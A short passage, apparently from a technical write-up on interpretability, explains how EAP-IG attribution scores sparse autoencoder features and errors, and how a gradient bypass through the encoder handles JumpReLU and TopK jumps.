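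EAP-IG's formula avoids this mistake because it uses the total change in each quantity. The feature changes by 2 and the error by 0, so with a gradient of 1 their scores are 2 and 0. Gradients passed back through an encoder to earlier layers can still miss the encoder's jumps. Marks and colleagues bypass the encoder and pass the gradient to earlier layers as if the autoencoder were not there. They did this to restore the exact gradient after treating ε as a constant, but the same bypass would work for JumpReLU and TopK.
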